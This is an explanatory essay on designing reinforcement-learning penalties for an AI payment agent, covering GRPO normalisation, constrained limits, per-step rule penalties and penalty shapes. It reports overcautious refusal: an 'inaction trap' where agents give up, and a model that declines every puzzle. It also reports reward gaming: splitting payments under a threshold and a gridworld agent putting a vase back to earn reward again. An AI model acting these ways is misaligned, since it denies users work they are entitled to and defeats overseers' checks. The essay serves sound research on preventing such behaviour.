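The simplest repair is to subtract the group average and do nothing else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this formula Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". In the example, the wrong payment would score −9.55 for the $1,000 loss and about −8,750 for the $1 million loss. On average, training would favour asking at exactly the amounts in the earlier table. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which may be one reason their penalties had the intended effect.

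The evidence on dropping the division is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. In *GDPO* (2026), small models learned to call tools with one reward for accuracy and another for correct formatting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it. Normalising the two rewards separately raised the figure to 81%, but would shrink a dollar penalty just as GRPO does.

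A developer could instead divide every dollar penalty by the same fixed number, which keeps their proportions. But a $1 million error would still count 1,000 times as much as a $1,000 error and could outweigh the rest of the batch. Training software often limits the size of each update for this reason, which again hides how large the largest errors were.

Restoring the amounts doesn't help if the agent never makes a serious mistake during training. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so progress on the remaining ones slows. The researchers trained a second model to find bad outputs so that the first could learn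 to avoid them. In a toy test with two-token replies, the chance of offensive language kept falling past the point where it levelled off under ordinary training, and average reward was nearly the same. Each training step took about twice as much computation.

For payments, a developer could add more forged invoices to the training tasks, but would then need to correct for them, because an agent that sees errors ten times as often as it should will learn the wrong threshold. If 20% of the payments the agent makes without asking go wrong in training, instead of 2%, it would follow the formula by asking about everything. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the standard remedy in risk estimation, which is to sample likely failures more often and then give each one less weight. Here, each wrong payment would count a tenth as much, and each correct one slightly more than before.

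Giving extra weight to the worst attempts without finding more of them may not work. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports that, in simulated network defence, catastrophes occurred in 9% of episodes with the extra weight and in 1% to 3.5% for versions without it. The rate was apparently higher because training had not yet produced enough varied episodes to learn from.

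Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training adjust the penalty. In Girgis and colleagues' method, the developer specifies how often the agent may break a rule, such as 1% of attempts. The penalty rises when violations exceed that limit and falls when they stay below it. This kept agents closer to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and mathematics, with task performance as good or better. A developer who doesn't know what κ should be could set a limit on the average loss per payment and let the software adjust κ.

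The published version records only whether a violation happened, so a wrong $10 payment counts as much as a wrong $10,000 one. The network defence study shows why that matters. Its constrained version had no catastrophic episodes, as the study defined them, but its average result across its worst tenth of episodes was worse than that of similar versions without the constraint across theirs.

### Penalising the risky step

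An agent might often pay into a supplier's new account without checking the number. Because forged invoices are rare, nearly all of those payments would still reach the supplier, and a reward based on the outcome would treat them as successes.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalise individual steps instead. A fixed program checks each action against rules, penalises each action that breaks one, and rewards each that complies. The agent still earns a reward for finishing the task, and the software normalises the two kinds of reward separately. They tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a computer, and counted destructive commands as violations. The results are averages over five training runs of a small model.

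| | Reward for outcome only | With penalties for destructive commands |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per task | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive commands per task | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the agent became more active. The difference in completed tasks was within the variation between runs. But the model failed nearly all the tasks either way, so the result doesn't show that a capable agent would keep its skill. On simpler administrative tasks, where models did succeed, the full method kept success high and nearly eliminated violations.

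The penalty works only alongside a reward for results. When Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems with only a penalty for errors, it avoided errors by giving up, and its success rate dropped to zero in all three runs. They call this the inaction trap. An airline service agent fell into it too, even though it had a reward for results, because a general rule about confirming before certain calls taught it not to make those calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but the agent did no better than with the reward for results alone.

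Replacing the fixed rules with the model's own judgement also failed. In a customer service test, a rule-based penalty resulted in 0.38 violations per task and a 33% success rate. When the same model acted as its own critic, there were 0.94 violations per task and no successes. Developers should therefore be wary of letting an agent estimate the stakes that determine its own reward.

This method penalizes every violation of a rule equally, whatever the damage, but a developer could combine it with the payment formula. Whoever writes the training invoices knows how often each kind is forged, so the software could subtract the expected loss, (1 − r) × (1 + κm), from the reward for every payment made without asking, whether or not that payment went wrong. At 98% reliability, the reward would be 0.96 for paying a $100 invoice and 0.78 for paying a $1,000 invoice, compared with 0.80 for asking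 about either. GRPO's division can't reverse that order, and the agent could learn from the risk of a disaster without experiencing one. This proposal is untested, and it covers only the risks that someone wrote into the invoices, not the agent's own mistakes.

### Linear, logarithmic and capped penalties

A developer worried about huge penalties might make them grow more slowly than the loss. With a question still costing 0.2, the choice makes an enormous difference to when the agent asks:

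| Penalty for losing m dollars | Penalty at $1 million | Ask above, 95% reliable | Ask above, 98% reliable | Ask above, 99.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: m / 100 | 10,000 | $300 | $900 | $3,900 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + m / 100) | 9.2 | About $1,900 | About $810,000 | No realistic amount |
| Linear up to a cap of 20 | 20 | $300 | $900 | Never |

The logarithmic penalty starts out like the linear one but flattens so quickly that a 98% reliable agent would send $800,000 without asking. Bernoulli's logarithm doesn't support this penalty, because in his formula each additional dollar lost reduces utility more than the one before.

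The capped penalty matches the linear one for less reliable agents, but above about 99% reliability, the agent never asks about anything. The linear penalty has neither fault, and an operator's hard limit can keep it from growing too large. If a gate blocks payments above $10,000, the penalty for a single payment never needs to exceed 100.

High penalties make an agent ask too often. In logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every question. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 72% of the time on one puzzle that the version without a penalty always solved. During training, the model also went through a phase of declining 97% of the easy puzzles before it recovered, so stopping too early would produce a needlessly cautious agent. The reward has to subtract enough for each request to prevent over-asking, and the deduction could grow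 with each request in a day, since needless requests make people read later ones less carefully.

An agent might also learn to split its payments. If a rule penalises any payment above $900 made without asking, the agent can move $9,000 in ten payments of $900 without a penalty. If every payment earns a completion reward, it also collects ten rewards instead of one. Penalties that flatten as losses grow create the opposite incentive, to combine payments. Suppose an agent wrongly issues 400 refunds of $49. The logarithmic penalty would total about 160 for separate refunds, but only 5.3 for one combined transfer of $19,600. The linear penalty is 196 either way. A developer can remove most of the incentive to split or combine payments by using a linear penalty on the total loss and giving the completion reward once per task.

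No one appears to have published a test for payment splitting, but agents have exploited penalties in comparable ways. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. One version of the penalty compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Under that version, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A developer should therefore give a payment agent tasks that it can complete with one payment or several, and check whether training has changed which it chooses.
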